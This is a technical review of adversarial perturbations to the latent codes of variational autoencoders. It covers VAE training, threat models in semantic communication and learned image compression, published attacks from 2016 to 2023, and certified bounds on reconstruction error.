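# Latent-space perturbations of variational autoencoders and certified bounds on their reconstructions

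## How a variational autoencoder works, and what it means to perturb its latent code

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together to compress data and rebuild it. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder turns a latent code back into a photograph. The decoder can also turn a random code into a new image that resembles the training data. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the model in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*.

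The decoder receives information about the input only through the code, so changing the code can change the output, and a small change to the code sometimes changes the output a lot. Some researchers search for these harmful changes. Others try to prove that, for a given decoder, no change to the code within a stated range can move the output more than a stated distance from the original. Such a proof is called a certified bound, or certificate.

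### Encoder, decoder and the noise between them

An ordinary autoencoder assigns one code to each input. The encoder of a VAE assigns a whole distribution of codes. For an input s it outputs two vectors, each as long as the code itself: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they describe a bell curve for every coordinate of the code, centred at μ and with spread σ. Statisticians call this distribution the posterior, because it describes which codes are plausible once the input is known. In symbols,

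q(z | s) = N(z; μ, diag(σ²)),

where z is the code, N stands for the Gaussian or normal distribution, and "diag" means that the coordinates vary independently of one another. Kingma and Welling chose independence for simplicity; their method also allows richer posteriors.

To obtain an actual code, the model draws a vector ε of standard Gaussian noise, stretches it by σ and adds the mean:

z = μ + σ ⊙ ε,

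where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If a coordinate has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the noise comes out at −2, that coordinate of the code is 0.3. This way of writing the sampling step, the reparameterisation trick, has a practical purpose, which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) sets out. All the randomness sits in ε, so z is a smooth function of μ and σ, and gradient-based training can carry derivatives through the sampling step into the encoder.

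The decoder also outputs a distribution, usually a Gaussian for real-valued data, and practitioners take its mean, D(z), as the reconstruction. The prior over codes, p(z) = N(0, I), is a Gaussian centred at the origin with standard deviation one in every direction. It is the same for all inputs, and practitioners draw codes from it to generate random samples.

### The training objective

Training pursues two aims at once. The decoder should rebuild the input well from noisy codes, and the posterior of each input should stay close to the prior. The model maximises

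L(s) = E[log p(s | z)] − KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)),

where E is the average over codes z drawn from the posterior.

The first term, the reconstruction term, is large when the decoder gives the original input a high probability. For a Gaussian decoder with variance one, log p(s | z) equals −½‖s − D(z)‖² plus a constant, so raising this term means lowering the squared error of the reconstruction.

The second term subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two coincide. With a Gaussian posterior and prior it has an exact formula, which Kingma and Welling derived:

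KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL term, but it carries no information about the input. Shrinking its standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8, and moving its mean to 2 (with σ still at 1) adds exactly 2. Precise codes improve reconstructions but increase the KL term, so training tends to leave σ small in the coordinates to which the decoder is most sensitive.

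The objective L(s) is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it never exceeds log p(s), the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the input. This bound on likelihood is separate from the bounds on reconstruction error that certificates provide.

The reconstruction term is an average, and this matters most for perturbations because nothing in the objective limits the largest error. Kingma and Welling found that one noise sample per input was enough if each training step used a large batch, for example 100 inputs. If a decoder fails on one code in ten thousand, with an error of 1,000, that failure adds 0.1 to the average error, so training does little to correct it.

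### Distances between outputs and distances between codes

Reconstruction error here means the squared Euclidean distance between the original input and the decoder's output, ‖s − D(z)‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. This measure is convenient for proofs but only roughly matches how people see differences between images. In a 28-by-28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an error of 0.1 in every pixel gives a total of 7.84, while changing eight pixels from black to white gives a similar total of 8, even though the two resulting images look very different.

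A worst case only makes sense over a limited set of perturbations, and most of the literature uses one of two shapes. An ℓ2 ball of radius r contains every point within Euclidean distance r of its centre. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r contains every point whose coordinates each differ from the centre's by at most r. In two dimensions these are a disc and a square. In d dimensions, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie at Euclidean distance r√d from its centre, so for the same r it allows increasingly larger perturbations than the ℓ2 ball as d grows. With a hundred coordinates, the corners are at ten times the radius of the ℓ2 ball.

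For VAEs it is natural to measure each coordinate in units of its own standard deviation. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, do so when they state what a robust decoder is. The resulting set is the latent box of radius α, which contains every code z with

|zⱼ − μⱼ| ≤ α σⱼ for every coordinate j.

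If α is 0.5 and two coordinates have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the first can move by up to 0.05 and the second by up to 0.5. The box is an ℓ∞ ball with each coordinate scaled by the standard deviation that the encoder outputs for the input.

A guarantee for a small box around the mean code leaves out most of the codes that the VAE would ordinarily sample from the posterior. A single Gaussian coordinate falls within one standard deviation of its mean about 68 per cent of the time, but all ten coordinates of a ten-dimensional code do so only about 2 per cent of the time. The box needs a radius of three standard deviations to hold roughly 97 per cent of the sampled codes.

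### Noise, tampering with the code, and tampering with the input

Random noise can move a latent code without anyone intending harm. The VAE adds such noise when it samples, and a radio channel adds more when it carries the code. In *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, Xi and Zhu (2025) write the received code as z + n, where z is the transmitted code and n is the channel noise. For random noise, the sensible questions are how large the error is on average and how often it exceeds a limit.

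An adversary with access to the code chooses its change deliberately. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, assume that this adversary can reach the code and can observe what the decoder returns for any code submitted to it. Starting from a code z⁰, the adversary looks for the code within Euclidean distance r of z⁰ whose reconstruction differs most from D(z⁰). In a targeted version the adversary instead looks for the code whose reconstruction comes closest to a chosen image. Lu and Chen compare the new output with the old output, whereas Dathathri and colleagues compare it with the original input. The triangle inequality connects the two measures:

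‖s − D(z)‖ ≤ ‖s − D(z⁰)‖ + ‖D(z⁰) − D(z)‖.

The error after an attack is at most the error that was there already plus the damage that the attack did.

Xi and Zhu describe an attacker with more freedom, who intercepts the code and substitutes another. The substitute can be far from the original, as long as it resembles legitimate codes statistically, so that the receiver does not notice the exchange. A latent box does not describe this attacker, and a certificate over a box gives no protection against a substitute outside it.

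An adversary may also have access only to the input. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) let this adversary add a perturbation δ to the input, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ c. The encoder then computes a new mean and standard deviation, which changes the code. One common strategy is to choose δ so that the posterior of the altered input resembles the posterior of a target image. This is called a "latent space attack" in the literature, which can be confusing because the adversary changes the code only through the encoder. The adversary can therefore reach only the codes that the encoder can produce from permitted inputs. A guarantee about the decoder extends to input attacks if its region contains all of those codes, and proving that it does requires a separate argument about the encoder.

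Good behaviour under random noise is weak evidence of robustness to either adversary. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image transmission system that tolerates random channel impairments may still fail under optimised perturbations. In a high-dimensional space, random noise rarely points in the few directions that do the most harm, whereas an optimiser searches for them.

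### Where codes lie open to interference

If the whole model runs on a single computer, someone who can alter the latent code can probably alter the output too, so the threat is a little artificial. It becomes practical when the encoder and decoder are in different places. Lu and Chen are concerned about communication and compressed sensing (the recovery of a signal from few measurements).

In semantic communication, a family of designs for wireless networks, the sender transmits the latent code instead of the pixels, and the receiver runs the decoder. Xi and Zhu expect all devices in such systems to share one standard encoder and decoder, as conventional systems share their modulation schemes. An attacker between the sender and receiver would then know the format of the code and have a copy of the decoder to test attacks on. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*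 (2026) assumes an equally informed adversary, who knows the encoder and decoder, observes the received signal and adds a perturbation designed for that one transmission.

Image compression has the same layout. Most modern learned codecs follow the VAE framework, according to *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026). The encoder computes a code, the codec rounds it to discrete values and packs those into a file, and a decoder elsewhere unpacks the file and rebuilds the picture. The JPEG AI standard fixes the decoder but leaves the encoder free (*Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, 2025), and the fixed part includes the decoder's weights (*Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, 2025). A compliant decoder must therefore accept codes from encoders its makers have never examined, which is a reason to want guarantees about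 the decoder alone.

However, the latent box fits these systems only loosely. Many of them have no Gaussian posterior, and so no σ to set the scale of a box. In a codec, a small corruption of the file also may not remain small after the decoder unpacks it. Lu and colleagues list error propagation among the drawbacks of the stronger probability models.

### The worst case, from below and from above

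The central question can now be put exactly. Given an input s, a trained decoder D and a radius α, what is

p* = max ‖s − D(z)‖² over all z in the latent box of radius α?

Dathathri and colleagues call the decoder robust at s and α if p* does not exceed a threshold τ. A VAE needs this threshold because almost any change to the code changes the output at least slightly, whereas a classifier's label either changes or stays the same. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* instead looks for the weakest attack that causes a prescribed amount of distortion. For the latent box, this is the smallest α at which p* reaches τ. Both versions describe the same curve of p* against α, since p* cannot decrease as the box grows.

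Computing p* would be hard even if the decoder were linear. The largest error would then occur at a corner of the box, but a box in 128 dimensions has 2¹²⁸ corners, about 3 × 10³⁸. A real decoder is nonlinear, so the code with the largest error may lie anywhere in the box.

An attack sidesteps the difficulty by searching, for instance by climbing the gradient of the error. Any code that it finds inside the box has some error L, and p* cannot be smaller than L. The attack has produced a lower bound, with the code itself as evidence. A certificate works from the other side. It replaces the maximisation by an easier problem, a relaxation, whose optimum is at least as large as p*, and so yields an upper bound U. Suppose that for some image the mean code gives an error of 12, the best attack reaches 30, and the certificate stands at 45:

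```
0         12                30                    45
|---------|-----------------|=====================|-------->
      mean code        attack (L)          certificate (U)
```

The true worst case p* lies somewhere on the double line. If the threshold τ is 50, the certificate proves that no code in the box breaks the limit. If τ is 25, the attack has found a code that does. If τ is 40, neither method determines whether such a code exists. The gap of 15 may come from a weak attack that missed a much worse code, or from a loose certificate that counts outputs the decoder can never produce, and we can't tell which from the gap alone. A small gap would show that both methods are accurate, because each result would be close to p*.

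A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, which here means that U is never below p*. A method that returned infinity for every image would be sound, so a useful method must also be tight, with U close to p*. Complete methods compute the exact extremes of a network's output, while incomplete methods compute outer bounds on them. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes the usual tradeoff, in which complete methods take more computation and scale less well. An incomplete method can be sound and still fail to certify a robust decoder.

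Attacks offer no equivalent of this soundness, because a failed attack proves nothing about the codes it did not try. Barrett and colleagues note that defences for other kinds of model looked strong in tests until someone devised a better attack.

Many studies report the share of test inputs that meet the threshold rather than the errors themselves, which reverses the direction of the bounds. The certified share is a lower bound on the share that is robust, while the share that survives an attack is an upper bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) states that, for classifiers, the set of inputs a relaxation can certify depends on how tight its bound is. A low certified share may therefore reflect a fragile network or a loose bound, and only a comparison with a strong attack helps to distinguish the two.

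## Attacks on the latent code, 2016 to 2023

The first attacks on VAEs altered the input image, which changed the latent code through the encoder. Researchers began altering the code directly in 2017, and in 2023 Lu and Chen published what they describe as the first systematic study of how well generative autoencoders withstand such attacks. Attacking the code directly tests only the decoder, rather than the encoder and decoder together, and a model that does well against one kind of attack may do worse against the other.

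### Reaching the code through the input

In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) tried to alter an image slightly so that a VAE would reconstruct it as a different image chosen by the attacker, such as a 3 reconstructed as a 7. They first searched for a change to the input that brought the decoder's output as close as possible to the target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They then tried to match the target's latent code, because the decoder will reconstruct the target from any image that has the target's posterior.

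The attack looks for the change δ that minimises

KL(q(z | s + δ) ‖ q(z | t)) + C‖δ‖,

where s is the original image, t is the target and every pixel of s + δ must stay within its valid range. A large constant C keeps the change to the input small, and a small C lets the attack come closer to the target. For Gaussian posteriors the divergence has an exact formula. If the altered image has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the target has μᵗ and σᵗ, it equals

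½ Σⱼ [ (μⱼ − μⱼᵗ)² / (σⱼᵗ)² + (σⱼ / σⱼᵗ)² − 1 − 2 log(σⱼ / σⱼᵗ) ].

A gap of 1 between the two means adds 0.5 to this total if the target's standard deviation is 1, but 50 if it is 0.1. The attack therefore concentrates on the coordinates where the encoder gives the target the smallest standard deviation, and the decoder tends to be most sensitive to these.

Tabacof and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They ran it on 25 random pairs of images, with 100 values of C for each pair. Changes of the size that would fool a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged. As the changes grew, the output approached the target roughly in proportion until the two posteriors matched, after which larger changes brought it no closer. They had hoped for a sudden jump but did not find one. In a few hand-tuned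 examples, the altered image still resembled the original while its reconstruction approached the target.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) studied the same problem at about the same time in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* and described a situation in which it would matter. A sender and a receiver share a VAE and exchange only latent codes to save bandwidth. Without tampering with the transmission, an attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes it and passes it on, and the receiver's decoder produces a request to send money to the attacker's account.

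Their experiments compared three attacks. The classifier attack trains a classifier on the latent codes and looks for an altered image whose code the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The output attack matches the decoder's output to the target's reconstruction, and the code attack minimizes the Euclidean distance between the altered image's code and the target's. On MNIST, the code attack required the smallest average change to the image (a Euclidean length of 2.96, against 3.36 for the classifier attack and 3.68 for the output attack). The code attack took 236 seconds per thousand images, compared with 734 for the output attack, which runs the decoder at every step. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 outputs passed as the target digit 0 under the code attack and about 5 under the output attack, though the code attack made somewhat larger changes to the images (2.80 against 2.36).

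The classifier attack almost always fooled its classifier, but it often failed to change the reconstruction as intended. When Kos and colleagues chose 4 as the target digit, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4. A latent code can cross a classifier's boundary without producing a convincing image of the new class, so a changed label is poor evidence that the reconstruction has changed.

These figures come from a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose decoder also trains against a second network that learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images. Kos and colleagues attacked plain VAEs too, but mostly left out those results because the reconstructions were lower quality. In one test they reported, a crude attack that takes a single gradient step changed the digit in none of the plain VAE's reconstructions and in only two of the VAE-GAN's.

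### Scoring attacks on a continuous output

A reconstruction changes gradually under attack, so there is no clear point at which the attack succeeds, as there is when a classifier's label changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) instead uses the area under the distortion–distortion curve (AUDDC), which summarizes the whole trade-off between input and output distortion in a single number.

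The measure is the area under a curve plotted from 51 attacks on a pair of images, each with a different value of C. The horizontal axis shows how much the attack changed the input, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the original and the target. The vertical axis shows how far the output remains from the target, on a scale where 1 is the ordinary reconstruction of the original and 0 is the model's best reconstruction of the target. If the model resists the attack, the curve stays high and the area is close to 1. If the curve falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 by the time the input has changed by half the distance to the target, the area is ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

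Plain VAEs scored at about this level. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compared them with convolutional VAEs and with DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds its image over several steps and can use attention to work on one patch at a time. They attacked the output as well as the latent code, using the KL objective for the latent attack. The averages over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA (celebrity faces) were as follows.

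| Model | Attack on the code | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, without attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that both recurrence and attention made DRAW more resistant, but the last column supports this only in part. An adversary can choose the stronger attack, so the lower figure in each row is the better estimate of a model's resistance. By that measure, DRAW scores 0.47, well above the plain VAE's 0.25 but far below 0.95. Without attention it scores 0.26, about the same as the plain VAE. Under the output attack, a version without attention that took only one step scored 0.27, so the extra steps gained nothing. With attention, going from one step to sixteen raised the score under the same attack from 0.37 to 0.47. Recurrence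 therefore seems to have helped against this attack only when combined with attention, and much of DRAW's apparent strength came from an attack poorly suited to DRAW.

None of these attacks reproduced a target well without leaving visible marks on the input.

### Input attacks without a target

A targeted attack may miss the worst reconstruction, because the worst one need not resemble any real image. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, dropped the target and looked for the input change that moves the reconstruction furthest. Their maximum damage attack solves

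max ‖D(μ(s + δ) + ε ⊙ σ(s + δ)) − D(μ(s))‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ c,

where ε is the usual sampling noise. It measures damage from the clean reconstruction rather than from the original input, so it estimates the worst-case error only up to the error that was there before the attack.

Camuto and colleagues used it to test how the damage reaches the decoder. They attacked 25 images for each of several VAEs, with c = 10, and let the altered image affect only the posterior mean, only the standard deviation, or both. Nearly all the damage came through the mean. To turn a guarantee about the decoder into one about inputs, the main task is therefore to bound how far the mean can move. The attacks were large, though. On an MNIST image, a change of length 10 is about 0.36 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the code-matching attack of Kos and colleagues averaged about 0.1.

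Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, used an untargeted attack that takes less computation. A small change δ to the image moves the mean code by roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the mean with respect to the pixels. The attack finds the direction that the encoder stretches most by maximising ‖Jδ‖² over all δ of length at most 1. It computes J only once per image and never runs the decoder.

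They also attacked NVAE, a large hierarchical VAE that spreads its code over many levels. The attack worked best when it matched only the top few levels to those of a target face. On MS-SSIM, an index of structural similarity on which 1 means identical, the altered faces scored 0.97 to 0.99 against the originals, but their reconstructions scored only 0.25 to 0.46 against the originals' reconstructions. The reconstructions took on the target's hairstyle, smile and face direction without copying the target exactly. The test covered only 45 altered images, but it weakens the conclusion, drawn in 2016 and 2018 from much smaller models, that attacks on autoencoders need visible changes to the input.

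### LatentPoison: one change for every code

In *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) placed the attacker between the encoder and decoder. The attacker learns a single vector Δz and adds it to the code of any image to change a feature of the output, in their case whether a CelebA face is smiling.

To learn Δz, they decode z + Δz, pass the result to a classifier and minimise

(classification loss against the opposite label) + ‖Δz‖.

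The second term keeps the change small, as measured by either the Euclidean norm or the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, favours changing only a few of the 200 coordinates.

A separate classifier scored the results. For a VAE trained in the ordinary way and a Euclidean penalty, its average confidence that a face was smiling was 0.79 for ordinary reconstructions of smiling faces and 0.98 for unsmiling faces with altered codes. Its average confidence that a face was not smiling was 0.85 for ordinary reconstructions of unsmiling faces and 0.95 for smiling faces with altered codes. The paper doesn't report the share of faces that changed class, but it must be at least nine in ten in either direction, because a mean of 0.98 allows at most about 4 per cent of faces to score below 0.5, and a mean of 0.95 at most about 10 per cent.

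The altered faces looked more typical of their new class than unaltered reconstructions did, so a receiver monitoring the classifier's confidence might notice. A receiver could also inspect the codes. Creswell and colleagues assumed that each coordinate follows a standard Gaussian across the dataset, so that only 0.5 per cent of values fall outside ±2.807. Adding 1 to a coordinate raises this share to 4 per cent, adding 2 raises it to 20 per cent, and adding 5 raises it to 98 per cent. By this test, they judged that only some of the attacks with the Euclidean penalty were likely to escape notice. The ℓ1 attacks concentrate the change in a few coordinates, which have to move further.

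It is debatable whether this shows a weakness in the decoder. Creswell and colleagues attribute their success to the nearly linear structure of the latent space, in which a straight line between two codes produces a smooth transition between two images. A code is supposed to represent whether someone is smiling, so a decoder that adds a smile when the code changes accordingly is working as intended. The experiment does show that a receiver cannot trust an unprotected code. It is less informative about the worst-case error, because the attack penalises the size of Δz without capping it, so there is no stated region of codes that a certificate could cover.

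### Gradient attacks within a fixed radius

Lu and Chen used no classifier and kept the altered code within Euclidean distance r of the original. Their untargeted attack moves the reconstruction as far as possible from the original reconstruction, measured by mean squared difference, and their targeted attack moves it as close as possible to a chosen image.

They solve both problems with projected gradient steps. Each step computes the gradient of the objective J with respect to the code, moves the code in a direction that improves the objective, and brings it back if it has left the permitted region. For the untargeted attack the update is

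z ← Clip(z + η · sign(∇J(z))),

where sign replaces each component of the gradient by +1 or −1 and η is the step size. Lu and Chen used ten steps with η = 1.

They attacked standard VAEs with 10 latent dimensions on MNIST, 30 on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 128 on CelebA. The maximum radius r was 1 on the first two datasets and 2 on CelebA. They also trained two variants that replace the KL term with another way of making the codes look Gaussian. One uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a batch of codes with random draws from the prior, and the other uses the Shapiro–Wilk test (SWT), a statistical test of normality. As r increased, the untargeted attack steadily worsened all three models' reconstructions on all three datasets.

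The targeted attack mostly used an entirely black image as its target. At r = 1.0, the standard VAE returned nearly black images in place of MNIST digits. Although this destroyed the digits, the attack only had to erase their strokes, because most of an MNIST image is already black.

Lu and Chen plotted image quality against the radius r and measured the area between the curve and a fixed limit, with a larger area meaning a more robust model. One of their quality measures was LPIPS, which compares images using the internal features of a trained image classifier and matches human judgement better than squared error does. With the limit at 0.15, a decoder whose output never changed would score 0.15 over radii from 0 to 1. None of the three regularisers did best on every dataset. The SWT model did best on MNIST (0.129, against 0.098 for the standard VAE and 0.069 for MMD), the MMD model on FashionMNIST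 and the standard VAE on CelebA.

### The strength and scale of the attack

These results are lower bounds, and the attack was probably weaker than it could have been. A step of 1 in each of ten coordinates has a Euclidean length of √10, about 3.2, more than three times the largest radius in the MNIST tests and 32 times the radius at r = 0.1. If clipping shrinks each change back to length r, the position of the perturbed code depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient, and ten steps try at most ten such positions.

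The signed step moves every coordinate by roughly the same amount. If the decoder is sensitive mainly to one coordinate, the most harmful change would move that coordinate by the full r, but the signed step moves it by only r/√10, or 0.32r, with 10 coordinates and by 0.09r with 128. Smaller steps along the gradient itself would avoid this and would probably find worse reconstructions at the same radius. The settings also make models harder to compare, since a model may score higher because this search works badly on it.

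The radius is also in absolute latent units, not scaled by the standard deviations that the encoder outputs. A shift of 1 gives an ordinary sample for a coordinate with σ = 1, but for one with σ = 0.1 it is ten standard deviations, far beyond the codes that the decoder received in training for that image. Lu and Chen give no values of σ, so readers can't tell whether their near-black digits came from codes inside a latent box of moderate size or from codes that the VAE would practically never produce. Their attack results therefore can't be compared directly with a certificate over a latent box.

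A fixed radius is also a larger relative change to a short code than to a long one. A random draw from the prior has a typical length of √d in d dimensions, which is about 3.2 for MNIST, 5.5 for FashionMNIST and 11.3 for CelebA. The largest permitted changes were therefore 32, 18 and 18 per cent of these lengths.

### Training the decoder on attacked codes

Lu and Chen added a second stage to each training step to train the decoder on harmful codes found by an attack. After the VAE's ordinary update on a batch of images, the attack starts from sampled codes for the same images and searches for harmful ones nearby. A second update then changes only the decoder, reducing the error between the original images and its reconstructions from the attacked codes.

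Lu and Chen trained with r = 0.05 and tested at much larger radii. The new decoder was more robust than the ordinary one as measured by LPIPS. As measured by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, it was better at small radii but worse at larger ones. They attributed this to the training radius, since training did not include codes from stronger attacks.

The radius was small even compared with the VAE's own noise. If all ten coordinates of an MNIST code had σ = 0.1, ordinary sampling would move the code by about 0.32 in a random direction, six times as far as the training attack. The attack still adds something because its direction is chosen rather than random, but training with larger radii would have been a better test of the idea. Larger radii might also make the images more uniform. Lu and Chen suspect that robust decoders have this effect, because a decoder that returns the same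 picture for all nearby codes can show fewer differences between them. They left this for later work.

Latent adversarial training gives no guarantee either, since it lowers the error only on the codes that the attack finds.

### Variational against deterministic autoencoders

Lu and Chen found that VAEs were slightly more sensitive to changes in the code than autoencoders without noise, although training a decoder on noisy codes might be expected to make it less sensitive. They compared their MMD and SWT models with deterministic versions whose encoders output the code directly instead of a mean and a standard deviation, and kept the rest of the architecture and the training objective the same.

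On MNIST the deterministic MMD model had an LPIPS area of 0.0490, against 0.0431 for the variational one, a lead of 14 per cent. The lead fell to 3 per cent on FashionMNIST (0.0339 against 0.0329) and almost vanished on CelebA (0.0376 against 0.0375). The SWT pair followed the same pattern. Lu and Chen connect the shrinking gap with the growing number of latent dimensions, but the images also became more complex and the attack radius changed relative to the length of the code, so the cause remains unclear.

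The attack batches held only 8 images each and the scores have no error bars, so a difference of 0.0001 is not meaningful and even the MNIST gap is hard to judge. The comparison also leaves out the standard VAE, because Lu and Chen built no deterministic version of the model with the KL term. The variational SWT model scores 0.0432 on MNIST here but 0.129 in their earlier comparison of regularisers. They state the same settings for both and don't explain the difference, so the scores are best compared only within a single table.

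The order was different for attacks on the input, where Tabacof and colleagues found VAEs slightly more resistant than deterministic autoencoders on both of their datasets. The two findings are compatible, because a noisy encoder can make it harder to alter an image so that it maps to a harmful code, even if the decoder handles such codes no better.

### Disentangling

In a disentangled representation, each coordinate of the code controls a separate recognisable feature, such as hair colour. A common way to encourage this is to strengthen part of the training penalty by a factor β. The β-VAE multiplies the whole KL term, while the β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation, the part of that term that measures statistical dependence between coordinates.

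*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) reported that models with a total-correlation penalty outperformed standard VAEs under every input attack tested, whether it targeted the code or the output. A hierarchical version, Seatbelt-VAE, did better still. Camuto and colleagues found a similar result for the β-VAE under maximum damage attacks and traced it to the encoder. As β increased, the encoder's standard deviations grew and its derivatives shrank, so the same change to the image moved the mean code less.

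When Lu and Chen attacked the code of a β-TCVAE directly, stronger disentangling made the model less robust. On MNIST with the all-black target, the LPIPS area fell from 0.0209 at β = 1 to 0.0179 at β = 50, and the SSIM area fell from 0.0843 to 0.0744. Most of the decline came at high values of β, since at β = 5 the LPIPS area was still 0.0208 and the SSIM area had risen slightly. A third measure, which compares whole sets of images rather than pairs, showed no steady trend. The drops were about 14 per cent at most, on one simple dataset, and were again reported without error bars.

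The two results are consistent if disentangling makes the encoder less sensitive and the decoder more sensitive. For small changes, the damage from an input attack is roughly proportional to the encoder's sensitivity times the decoder's. Suppose a larger β halves the encoder's sensitivity and makes the decoder 20 per cent more sensitive. An input attack then does 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times as much damage as before, while a direct attack on the code does 1.2 times as much.

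Raising β may not even protect against input attacks. Kuzina and colleagues trained β-VAEs on FashionMNIST with β up to 10 and confirmed that the posteriors of the altered and original images grew closer as β increased. However, the reconstructions of the altered images remained closer to the target than to the original, and the attacks needed no larger changes to the input. Part of the apparent gain may come from the measure used to compare posteriors, a symmetric form of the KL divergence. It divides the gap between means by the variance, so wider posteriors count as closer even if their means have moved just as far. Testing the explanation directly would require attacking the same trained model through both its input and its code, which none of these studies did.

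## Why a small latent change can alter the output so much: explanations from 2018 to 2026

A small change to the code can alter the output a lot if the decoder is steep near that code, if the effects of many coordinates add up, or if the new code is unlike any the decoder received in training. One attack can exploit all of these at once. How steep a decoder appears also depends heavily on the unit used to measure the change.

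### Steep directions in the decoder

The decoder Jacobian, J, is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's outputs with respect to the latent coordinates at one code. For a model with 10 latent dimensions and 28-by-28 images, it has 784 rows and 10 columns, and column i lists how fast each pixel changes as coordinate i increases. For a small change δ,

D(z + δ) ≈ D(z) + Jδ.

The matrix J turns a small ball of codes with radius r into an ellipsoid of outputs. The half-axes of the ellipsoid have lengths g₁r, g₂r and so on, where g₁, g₂, … are the singular values of J from largest to smallest. In this approximation, a latent change of length r moves the output by at most g₁r, and a change in the worst direction moves it by exactly that much.

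If one singular value dominates, random steps change the output much less than the worst step of the same length. Suppose g₁ is 20 and the other nine singular values are 1. At r = 0.1, the worst step produces a squared change of 4, while a step in a random direction produces (400 + 9)/10 × 0.01 on average, or about 0.41.

The reconstruction error also depends on the mistakes that the model already makes. If e = s − D(μ) is the error vector at the mean code, the squared error after the change is

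‖e − Jδ‖² = ‖e‖² − 2e·Jδ + ‖Jδ‖².

If the squared error at the mean code is 12 and an attack moves the output by 0.5, the new squared error is 12.25 when the output moves at right angles to the existing error e, but 15.7 when it moves directly away from the original image. For small steps, an attacker may therefore increase the error more by adding to the existing error than by choosing the latent direction that changes the output most.

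All of this holds only near the code at which J was computed. Many decoders are piecewise linear, and J changes abruptly from one piece to the next, so a decoder whose output changes slowly around the mean code may change quickly elsewhere in the latent box. A guarantee needs a bound on the rate of change over the whole region, such as a certified Lipschitz constant.

### How the encoder's noise adjusts to the decoder

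A linear decoder shows exactly how training makes the encoder's noise small in the coordinates where the decoder is steep. Let D(z) = Wz + b, where W has columns w₁ to w_d, and let γ be the variance that the decoder's Gaussian assigns to each pixel. The noise has mean zero and is independent across coordinates, so the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E‖s − D(z)‖² = ‖s − D(μ)‖² + Σᵢ σᵢ²‖wᵢ‖².

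The reconstruction term of the training objective is this error divided by −2γ, plus a constant. Together with the KL term, the part of the objective that contains σᵢ is

−σᵢ²‖wᵢ‖² / (2γ) − ½(σᵢ² − log σᵢ²).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to σᵢ² is zero, so 1/σᵢ² = 1 + ‖wᵢ‖²/γ, or

σᵢ² = 1 / (1 + ‖wᵢ‖²/γ).

With γ = 1 and a column of length 10, the best σ is about 0.1. A step of half a standard deviation then moves the output by about 0.5, but an absolute step of 0.5 moves it by 5, so the squared error is a hundred times larger. The same calculation for other column lengths gives the following values.

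| Column length | Best σ | Output change for a step of 0.5σ | Output change for a step of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 |

How fragile a model looks therefore depends on the unit of the radius. In absolute units, the last decoder is ten times as fragile as the one before it, while in units of σ the two are almost identical. The product σᵢ‖wᵢ‖ stays below √γ however steep the decoder is. Lu and Chen measured their radii in absolute units, so their attacks make models with less steep decoders look more robust, even if a steeper decoder receives correspondingly more precise codes.

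In an autoencoder without noise, the absolute size of a latent change has no fixed meaning. Dividing every code by 100 and multiplying the decoder's first-layer weights by 100 leaves the reconstructions the same but makes the decoder's gradient with respect to the code 100 times as large. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a related effect in an autoencoder for text, where the variance of the latent coordinates collapses towards zero unless noise is added to the decoder's input. The noise forces the codes to spread out, because the decoder could not otherwise tell them apart.

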